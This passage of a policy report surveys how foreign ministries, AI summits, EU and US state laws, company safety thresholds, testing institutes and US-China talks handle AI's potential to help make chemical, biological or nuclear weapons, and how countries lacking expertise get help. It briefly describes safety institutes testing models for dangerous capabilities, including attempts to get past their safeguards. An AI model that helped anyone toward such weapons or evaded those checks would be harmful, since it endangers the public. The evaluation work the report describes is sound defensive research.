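The US State Department has changed course more than any other ministry in the table. It wrote and promoted a political declaration on military AI in 2023, but two years later its diplomats voted against UN resolutions on military AI and on AI in nuclear command. In between, the department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, planned a new bureau for emerging threats, including AI, and in July 2025 laid off more than 1,300 people across all its work. That total does not show how many arms control specialists left, but having fewer staff makes it harder for the department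 to work out the details of its proposed worldwide verification system.

Britain's foreign office prefers to work through existing bodies. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, and Britain helped host the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. British statements usually present AI as both a danger and a tool. This makes them easy for others to support but also means they seldom commit Britain to anything new.

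China's foreign ministry has published position papers on AI since 2021. In the first, on military uses, it asked major powers in particular to be cautious and not to seek absolute military superiority. China disagrees with Germany and the United States on export controls. In 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution that criticised undue restrictions on exporting technology to developing countries for peaceful uses. China would therefore object to a rule that kept powerful biological software from foreign customers, and many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement probably would too.

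India's external affairs ministry held a conference in New Delhi on 1 and 2 December 2025 for the 50th anniversary of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), with a focus on developing countries. The minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, criticised the treaty for having no system for checking compliance, no permanent technical body and no way to follow new science. He presented India's proposal for a national implementation framework covering high-risk agents, oversight of research with both peaceful and hostile uses, domestic reporting, incident management and training.

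None of these parts is specifically about AI, but a government could write its research oversight rules to cover AI models that design proteins or genomes. A country can also introduce national measures without waiting for consensus in Geneva, which a new treaty body would need. But if each government applies the framework for itself, rules would differ between countries, and a careless laboratory or company could stay where they are weakest.

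Morocco and Switzerland have neither nuclear weapons nor any of the largest AI companies, but both have gained influence as hosts. Foreign Minister Nasser Bourita opened the Rabat conference with Arias, according to OPCW (2024), and Morocco later provided the vice-chair of the OPCW's AI group. Swiss institutions supplied two of the three speakers on the chemical panel in Berlin. Mexico instead sought votes in the General Assembly, which adopted its resolution on nuclear command, but none of the nuclear-armed states that the resolution was meant to bind voted for it.

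### Which meetings led to something

A conference can produce money, an instruction to an organisation, or wording that governments accept. By that measure, the Swiss conference series did best, although it never aimed at an agreement. Its organisers put a precise question to a drug company that had access to the technology. The question led to the drug-discovery experiment and was more useful than another general panel, because the experiment gave the OPCW's scientists and governments a concrete case to discuss.

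The Seoul summit produced a text, but its sentence on nuclear weapons only repeated the 2022 pledge. The Berlin meeting produced no text, and its clearest link is to the next conference. The Rabat meeting involved more states and more technical detail, but Arias had announced the OPCW's working group three months before the meeting opened. India presented its proposal at the New Delhi meeting, days before the BWC talks resumed. Those talks ended that month without a report.

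Supporters say that this is the wrong test for a new subject. The European Leadership Network argues that it would be an important step towards effective rules if experts and officials could agree at such meetings on which "guardrails and speed bumps" are needed. A civil society statement published by SSPC, a research group in New Delhi, credits Berlin and Rabat with starting "much-needed conversations". Diplomats are unlikely to write a good rule about a problem they have never discussed, and a hasty rule could restrict useful medicine or miss the real danger.

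This defence is convincing for a first meeting but less so for a third or fourth. By late 2026 governments had the OPCW's 120-page report, several years of expert meetings and better experiments than in 2024. A new conference could show its value by assigning a task with a deadline, such as drafting a list of warning signs for the next OPCW conference.

### What foreign ministries lack

Diplomats seldom test AI models themselves, and they rarely have the legal power to order a company to change one. They also lack most of the secret information needed to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. Defence and energy ministries hold the knowledge about nuclear weapons, and defence laboratories and health institutes hold the knowledge about chemical and biological agents.

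Even export controls are often another ministry's responsibility. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export certain advanced laboratory instruments, partly because data from the instruments could help train biological design tools. The State Department takes part in such decisions and negotiates with other exporting countries, but it does not issue these licences.

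If Britain's AI Security Institute found that a new model gave unusually useful advice about a toxic chemical, it would need chemists, perhaps from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, to judge whether the advice would work. It would then tell the model's developer, which could change the model. The foreign office could warn other governments at the OPCW, but probably only in general terms, because the details might be secret or help an attacker. Other states would have to trust the warning without seeing the evidence.

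### How governments coordinate the work

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI divided responsibilities among US agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration was to lead classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and the State Department was to write a strategy on international norms. Each task suited the agency's expertise, but the plan relied on the White House to coordinate the agencies. The Trump administration has since changed much of Biden's AI policy and renamed the institute.

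Britain gives the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, a central role in biosecurity. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy made one minister responsible for biosecurity and covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks. The energy department and the foreign office still handle chemical weapons, so an official who wants a single British position on AI and all these weapons has to consult several departments.

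In Germany, the cabinet adopts the annual arms control report and the foreign ministry sends it to parliament. The *Annual report on arms control 2025*, an English summary, says that governments must better understand the opportunities and risks of AI and biotechnology. According to *Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), the office wrote a working report on AI, biotechnology and biological weapons at the Defence Committee's initiative and discussed it in public with the research committee on 8 July 2026. The working report gives members of parliament advice that does not come from the ministry they are supposed to supervise.

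Officials also tend to divide AI by who uses it. SIPRI's yearbook chapter on AI in 2025 treats military AI separately from the dangers of civilian AI. The German annual report makes a similar division. Its chapter on future technologies is mostly about armed forces and autonomous weapons, and it discusses AI in biology under the BWC. A commercial model that can design a virus is not military AI, and it is a biological weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. Unless a government names one official to follow such models, the officials responsible for military AI and those responsible for biological weapons can each assume that the others are doing it.

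## What do AI summits, AI laws and US-China talks add?

Technology and business ministries also deal with AI and these weapons. Their officials consider what harm an AI model could do, usually with chemical and biological weapons near the top of the list, while arms control diplomats ask whether AI makes a particular weapon easier to build. Since 2023 technology officials have written summit statements, collected promises from companies and set up institutes to test models. The European Union and two American states have also passed laws. Unlike the weapons treaties, which bind states, these laws bind companies, and they are the only part of this work with legal force.

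### What governments wrote at the summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which said they were "especially concerned" by risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The declaration does not use the word "weapon".

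The wording became much more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using "chemical or biological weapons, as well as their means of delivery". They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540. The statement linked the summits to the treaties, but it is not binding and assigns no tasks to the treaty bodies.

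The Seoul wording leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. It also covers only non-state actors, so a model that helped a government's secret weapons programme would not fit the description. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and campaign groups to define the thresholds above which a model without added safeguards would pose a severe risk. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this plan as the main result and gave biological and chemical weapons as examples of such risks. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

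To set a threshold, governments would have had to decide what "meaningfully" means. If beginners completed a laboratory task twice as often with a model as with the internet alone, one government might call that meaningful help. Another might point out that the task is only one of many steps, or that success rose from 2% to 4%. Governments would also have had to choose between written and laboratory tests.

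The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no common thresholds. Its main statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and mentioned safety mostly when referring to the earlier summits. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it, and the British government complained that it did not adequately address national security.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration, reprinted in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), does not mention weapons. Its passage on security says only that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and favours voluntary measures led by industry. Its practical projects are also voluntary and cover subjects such as training, energy use and access to computing power. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "thinner on binding commitments"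 than on investment.

| Summit | Support | United States | China | What the main text says about these weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Concern about biotechnology; no mention of weapons |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Nothing specific |
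| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The New Delhi declaration started with 88 supporters, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later count of 91. More governments joined as the summits shifted their focus from dangerous uses to development. The shift helped countries that had been left out of earlier discussions, but the summits dropped the plan for common thresholds from their agenda. The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which has lasted longer. It gives diplomats in any forum a shared account of the evidence on chemical and biological risks.

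### What the companies promised

In Seoul, 16 companies also accepted commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, although China's government did not join the ministers' statement. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that other organisations had joined by February 2025.

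Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit. The company would set thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable", explain how it chose them, and assess whether its models had reached them. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if safeguards brought the risk back below it. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

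The commitments do not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They do say that thresholds should align with international agreements that a company's home government has joined, which for most of these companies include the chemical and biological conventions. The companies chose the dangers and the wording themselves. Most of the largest American developers included these weapons in the policies they published in 2025:

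- Anthropic set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. At that point it would add stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model.
- OpenAI covered biological and chemical weapons. A model that gives beginners meaningful help with known threats needs safeguards before release, and one that helps experts create highly dangerous new threats needs them during development. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research.
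- Google DeepMind set a threshold for CBRN weapons based on how much a model would help people with low or medium resources cause mass harm.
- Meta covered chemical and biological weapons. It said it would not release a model in its "high" risk category unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop developing one in its "critical" category.
- Microsoft and Amazon included CBRN weapons, while xAI concentrated on chemical and biological ones.

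These thresholds differ in the kinds of attacker and weapon they cover, and in how much help a model must be able to give an attacker to reach them. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions without either breaking its promise.

When companies could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, they added safeguards and released it. The policies were meant to work this way, and users kept access to useful products. But each company decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, and it may have to decide when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

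The promise to stop is the hardest to keep under that pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain why in public. Nobody can fine a company for breaking them, although doing so could hurt its reputation.

### What European Union law requires

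The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this a legal duty. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and sets stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

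The Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, a company must consider whether its model makes an attack much more damaging or much easier for malicious people to carry out. Unlike the Seoul ministers, the code's drafters included radiological and nuclear weapons.

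A company that follows the code first defines levels of risk and decides which it can accept. It tests the model against those levels and normally brings in outside evaluators. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the results and the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or keep the model off the market.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

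Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No other public authority has comparable powers over AI models that might help someone make these weapons.

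The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover nuclear command. Its strictest rules are for general-purpose models, so a specialised model that only designs genomes, such as Evo, would probably fall outside them, even though it may be more useful to a trained biologist than a chatbot would be. The Commission can fine a company that publishes a dangerous open-weight model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

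### What American states require

The United States has no comparable federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, leading to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so the legal test is similar to the researchers' idea of uplift.

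Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

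The law lets companies set their own thresholds, so it mostly makes them keep their own promises. A company with a weak policy could fully comply with the law. But the law also penalises false statements about a model's danger, which the Seoul commitments could not do.

New York's RAISE Act also names these weapons and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government could weaken both laws, because Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

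The White House has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these terms is specific to weapons, and nobody can enforce them in court. The auditor could still be useful if companies let it examine their tests for chemical and biological risks and it is free to publish a critical opinion.

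### What the testing institutes do

Outside checks on AI models require people who can test them, and Britain and the United States each have a government institute that does this. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year and has also shifted its focus towards national security. Developers usually give the two institutes access to their models voluntarily.

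In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software development. Biological tests can include questions about laboratory problems, tasks with genetic sequences, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The British institute also studies chemical risks. In a December 2025 report on trends, it wrote that the best models had overtaken experts with doctorates on some of its chemistry and biology questions.

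Such testers have an advantage over both the companies and the treaty bodies because they do not sell the model and can work with government scientists who have secret knowledge about weapons. But they depend on companies for access and normally cannot stop a release. They may also have little time to test, since a company can give them a model shortly before its planned release.

The Seoul ministers wanted institutes in different countries to share testing methods and data. An international network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member. The network's published joint exercises have covered subjects such as testing in several languages, fraud, leaks of private data and hacking. Governments can share tests on these subjects more easily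 than a test on biological weapons, because a good set of dangerous questions could itself help an attacker.

There appears to be no public arrangement for sending the institutes' findings to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) or the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Diplomats can read the published summaries, which leave out the most sensitive results. The full report normally goes to the developer and the institute's own government.

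### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments and others. The panel assesses research and must not tell governments which policy to choose. The United States, which objected to a UN role in governing AI, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

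The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military matters, so the panel has no mandate to study AI in nuclear command. It could still examine the risk that a commercial chatbot helps a criminal make a poison. It is less clear whether its mandate covers software that helps a state's army develop a biological weapon.

The panel can reach governments that have no testing institute and never attended the early summits. Its reports will probably carry more weight with developing countries than a British or American assessment would. But it has no right to inspect models, and its members cannot see results that companies and institutes keep secret.

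### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have most of the leading AI companies, and Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. A safeguard that only one of the two adopts would therefore leave a large gap. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments had no standing channel for dangerous incidents involving AI models.

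Trump and Xi announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents after meeting in Washington in September 2026. They also agreed on a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments published almost the same text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), but the White House referred to super intelligence and the Chinese government to AI. Neither passage mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

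In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chemical and biological risks are most likely to come up in this exchange, since Western testing institutes already look for them. But China's public summary did not list testing as a topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

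Bessent also said that each government would quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. By 17 November, neither had explained publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents count as serious, or what the other side should do after a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

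The channel seems better suited to AI systems that break into foreign computers than to ones that help people make weapons. If American testers found that a Chinese open-weight model gave good advice about a toxin, Bessent's description implies that the warning would have to come from Beijing because the model is Chinese, but Beijing may not know about the problem. If the Americans raised it themselves, they might have to reveal how they tested the model, and China might suspect them of trying to discredit a competitor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information.

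Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

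The next day Bessent said in a CNBC interview that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. Bessent described the agreement in three ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

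The last version would let software choose the targets in an offensive ordered by an officer, because a human started the operation, while the first would require human involvement in choosing the targets too. All three presumably cover a nuclear launch, which goes beyond what Trump had previously said with Xi, but only the first might cover the software that sorts warnings of an attack. Without an agreed text, nobody can tell which version the two presidents had in mind.

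Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump also used the Shenzhen trip to reject "globalist" regulation of AI. He appears willing to make arrangements with Xi that he would oppose at the United Nations. The two were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their personal relationship has sped up the talks, but disputes over computer chips could quickly interrupt them.

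### Who is bound and who would hear about a dangerous model

| Instrument | Does it name these weapons? | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit statements | Chemical and biological, in Seoul only | Nobody in law | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments | No, but many company policies do | Nobody in law; signatories made a promise | The companies, with outsiders they invite |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | All four, in the code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU | European Commission |
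| California's law | All four | Developers of the largest models | State attorney general |
| New York's law, from 2027 | All four | Large developers | State authorities |
| White House accord | Not in the reported terms | Nobody in law; six companies made a promise | Outside auditors |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Can discuss non-military risks | Nobody | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Not in the published wording | Nobody in law; two governments made a promise | Nobody |

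Suppose in 2027 a large Californian company finds that its new general-purpose model helps beginners prepare a toxin much more than the internet does. Its own policy would require it to add safeguards before release. If it sold the model in the EU, it would have to describe the risk and the safeguards to the European Commission, which could test the model or keep it off the market.

California would require the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but the test result alone would probably not count as an incident, because nobody had been hurt. The American and British institutes could test the model if the company agreed. The US government might tell China's, though neither has said whether dangerous test results should be reported. Nobody involved would have a duty to tell the OPCW or the BWC's support unit, although the Chemical Weapons Convention and the BWC both cover toxins.

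## Who helps countries that lack the expertise?

Most of the officials who could act on a warning about a dangerous AI model work for a few wealthy governments. Many other governments have not finished writing the weapons bans into their own criminal law. According to OPCW (2026), 131 of the 193 states parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) report laws covering all the basic measures the treaty requires. Another 36 report laws covering some of them, and 26 have no such laws or have not reported any to the organisation.

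Suppose an AI company notices that a customer abroad is using its software to plan how to make a poison, and it alerts the police there. If developing a chemical weapon isn't a crime in that country, the police may have little to charge the customer with until someone gets hurt. They may also have nobody who can judge whether the plan would work, and no laboratory to test what they seize. Only 24 states have laboratories that meet the OPCW's standard for analysing environmental samples, and 14 have laboratories that meet its standard for biomedical samples.

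To recognise misuse of chemical software, a national authority now needs staff who understand both chemistry and AI, and private companies compete to hire them. International secretariats have the same problem, so the OPCW's expert group on AI proposed specialist posts and a training programme for states.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds all UN members, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. It bars governments from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to outlaw such efforts, account for and protect dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports.

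The resolution does not mention AI, but the materials it covers include technology on a state's own control list that someone could use to design or make one of these weapons. Each government decides whether to list a biological design tool, and would have to control exports of any tool it listed.

A committee of the Council's 15 members, helped by a Group of Experts, monitors what states do. According to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Council's work, 185 states have submitted a first report and 157 have named an official as a contact point. These figures are weak evidence of what a country can do today. Liberia, for example, last reported in 2013, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter by the UN staff who support the resolution.

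A state that needs help sends the committee a request. The experts can help make the request more precise, and the committee passes it to governments and organisations that have offered assistance. The committee has no large fund of its own, so a request can wait until a donor takes an interest. Organisations working in Latin America and the Caribbean met in Washington in February 2026, partly to list the requests still pending from the region.

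Costa Rica is one country that has found a donor. The Organization of American States led a first workshop there on a national action plan in August 2025. In April 2026, Germany paid for a meeting in San José of more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions to turn the country's priorities into specific measures. That many offices are needed because customs, health, farming, police and foreign affairs officials each control part of the problem.

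### Why the committee works slowly

The Group of Experts should have nine members but had only six in March 2026. Any committee member can currently block an activity the experts propose. The United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia wants them to work under the committee's strict direction. According to What's In Blue, the United States complained in November 2025 that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

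In 2025 the committee revised its yearly work programme six times without agreeing on any version. It approved the 2026 programme after a single draft. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who helped arrange this, told UNODA that the draft deliberately avoided subjects that could cause disagreement. Avoiding them was probably the only way to get the committee working again, but it makes the committee a poor place to settle new disputes, such as which AI tools need an export licence.

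The committee must complete a comprehensive review of the resolution by December 2027. Its preparations include updating each country's table of existing laws and controls. Council members mentioned rapid technological change when they discussed the resolution in March 2026, but AI does not appear to be a separate topic in the preparations.

### Where AI has entered the resolution's work

UNODA's support staff have done more with AI than the committee. In November 2025 they asked donors to fund an AI tool that would help national authorities identify controlled goods and spot suspicious exports. In June 2026 they were still inviting partners to provide money and technical help.

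The tool could help a customs officer with no scientific training. Breweries and vaccine plants both use fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes, and whether a fermenter needs an export licence depends on its size and design. The tool could compare the exporter's description with the control list and suggest the right entry. But it can be wrong, and an officer in a country without specialists is less likely to notice. The states that would gain most from the tool would therefore also need a specialist to call when its answer looks doubtful.

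UNODA has also used Spanish funding to add more science and technology to its online course on the resolution. In June 2026 its staff joined a symposium at the University of Warwick on how AI, drones and other technologies affect the resolution. Contributors presented proposals for articles, which may eventually give the 2027 review some material on AI.

### The Global Partnership

Much of the money for this kind of help comes from members of the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The Group of Eight industrialised countries, now the G7, founded it in 2002, and it has 31 members. The country that chairs the G7 also chairs the Partnership. According to the Global Partnership's *How We Work*, members meet twice a year with the organisations that carry out projects. The organisations present proposals, and members choose which to support with money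 or staff.

The Global Partnership's *GP Annex* values the 424 projects of 2024 at about 1.92 billion US dollars and the 344 projects of 2025 at close to 3.13 billion. The average value of a project doubled, from about 4.5 million to 9.1 million dollars. Davenport (2026) reports in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* that the 2025 projects covered 158 countries. Nearly half dealt with nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 with biological threats and 56 with chemical security. Her breakdown has no separate figure for AI.

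Canada presided over the Partnership in 2025 and wanted it to have a plan for new technologies. Its foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, funded two workshops and a final report with an action plan, according to the ministry's public spending record, *Grants and Contributions*. From 2 to 4 June 2025, weapons specialists met people from AI, synthetic biology and other technical fields at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre.

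Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), a rapporteur's summary of that meeting, concludes that little had been done to turn long-standing worries about technology into projects. Some members had paid for individual tools, such as INTERPOL's BioTracker, which uses machine learning to give early warning of biological threats. But these efforts were scattered, and many governments in poorer regions "remain on the sidelines". Small technology firms often did not know that their products could help someone make a weapon. The summary also warns against hackathons, in which programmers compete to find weaknesses, because one about these weapons could create new dangers.

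Participants proposed mapping the companies and researchers who should be involved, reviewing new technologies regularly and ranking the risks in a common framework. The Partnership could also send treaty bodies open letters with questions about technology. Most of these proposals would produce more meetings and documents. A more practical suggestion was to describe a problem and ask companies to solve it, as NATO does in its DIANA innovation programme. For example, members could ask for a cheap way to check whether a foreign import licence is genuine, then pay to test the best answer in a country that needs it.

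By the end of its presidency, Canada had announced a strategy and action plan covering AI, 3D printing, drones and gene editing, according to the Global Partnership. France took over in January 2026, aiming to improve governance, contact possible new members and increase publicity. In its opening statement, published by the Global Partnership (2026), France promised to carry out the updated priorities but set no separate goal for AI. The November 2026 version of the Global Partnership's *What's New* page offers the biological, chemical and general CBRN plans from Canada's year for download, but not the technology strategy. No project funded under the strategy appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether France did much with it.

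### What training has reached people

From 17 to 20 June 2025, the OPCW and China ran the OPCW's first training programme dedicated to AI, in Shanghai. It was mainly for developing countries and those with economies in transition. Participants learned how AI can help make chemical plants safer, and China demonstrated some of its tools. In April 2026 the OPCW held a workshop in Seoul on AI in the chemical industry, which also covered misuse.

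In May 2026 the OPCW and the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) held their first joint training, a workshop for scientists on policy and diplomacy, near The Hague. It covered shared concerns such as toxins and research with both peaceful and hostile uses. The OPCW's *Contribution to the Report of the Secretary-General* describes all three events but gives no attendance figures.

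Training in Geneva has mostly taken place around the BWC talks. On 17 August 2026, UNODA and AI Safety Asia ran "Outbreak Unknown", a 90-minute simulation about AI-enabled biological threats. Teams of diplomats, who needed no technical background, had to respond to a fast-moving health emergency with incomplete information and competing priorities. They then discussed what the exercise meant for the treaty. According to UNODA, the European Union paid for the series of events. Two days later, the United States and Germany held a lunchtime event on practical uses of AI in carrying out the treaty. UNIDIR also offers an advanced course on the BWC and quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups.

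Sponsors paid for 33 experts from developing states to attend the August session. This funding lets a small delegation have a specialist follow the scientific discussion while its diplomat negotiates.

Most other training is about laws, borders and emergencies. The EU pays for some of it through its CBRN Centres of Excellence, a network of partner countries. UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, supports the network and runs workshops on criminalising the misuse of CBRN materials. In 2025 it held these workshops for Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the United Arab Emirates. INTERPOL chairs a UN working group on emerging threats, with UNICRI, UNODA and the OPCW as vice-chairs.

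| Training or support | Period | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW courses and events on chemical safety and security | 2025 | 37 events, over 700 people |
| OPCW training on protection and emergencies | 2025 | 55 activities, over 1,100 people |
| OPCW conferences for states without full laws | 2025 | 2 conferences, 81 delegates from 37 states |
| OPCW laboratory courses, African participants | 2025 | 10 courses, 76 chemists |
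| India's course on Resolution 1540 and trade controls | February 2026 | Over 20 officials from nine countries |
| UNODA's online course on Resolution 1540 | Since 2019 | Nearly 2,000 users |
| Sponsorship for the BWC talks | August 2026 | 33 experts |

The programmes in the table help with AI risks, although none is mainly about AI. A trained customs officer, for example, can stop a suspicious shipment whether or not the buyer got advice from a chatbot.

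### Does the training work?

Attendance figures do not show whether officials can do anything new after a course, or whether they still have the same job a year later. The OPCW has better evidence for its laboratory work, because it can send laboratories samples and mark the results. In its first trial test on a toxin, 23 of the 28 participating laboratories got full marks, according to the OPCW. There appears to be no comparable evidence for the AI workshops. Organisers could show officials the same set of invented cases before and after a course and count how many suspicious ones they recognise each time.

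Outsiders can also check whether a country passes a law after receiving help. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, visited the OPCW for advice on the country's draft chemical weapons law, and the country adopted the law that September. The visit may have helped, but the OPCW reserves this programme for states already close to passing a law, so the Marshall Islands might have passed its law anyway.

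Donors have begun to evaluate their programmes as a whole. The policy institute Chatham House completed the first independent evaluation of the Global Partnership in February 2026. The Partnership's *GP Evaluation* page calls its contributions "unquestionable" but says their precise effect is harder to measure. Members have promised a joint reply to each recommendation. Global Affairs Canada (2025) separately evaluated Canada's own threat reduction programme from 2018 to 2024. That period ended before Canada's work on a technology strategy, so the evaluation cannot show whether help with AI works.

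Shortages of money and staff affect this work. The OPCW is already cutting back its operations, and it can postpone training more easily than an urgent inspection. Because of UN staff cuts, the Resolution 1540 committee has to allow more time for translation. In March 2026, UN bodies and regional coordinators discussed sharing the cost of joint projects because donors had less to give, according to UNODA.

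The help available also depends on donors. A British-funded project for laboratories in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean ended in March 2025, when its funding period closed. Host governments can influence the content too. China's demonstrations in Shanghai gave participants practical examples but gave Chinese products an advantage.

### Access to technology as a right

Many developing countries object to treating this help as a favour. They point out that they gave up these weapons in return for access to peaceful technology. Article XI of the CWC and Article X of the BWC promise cooperation in peaceful science, and Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

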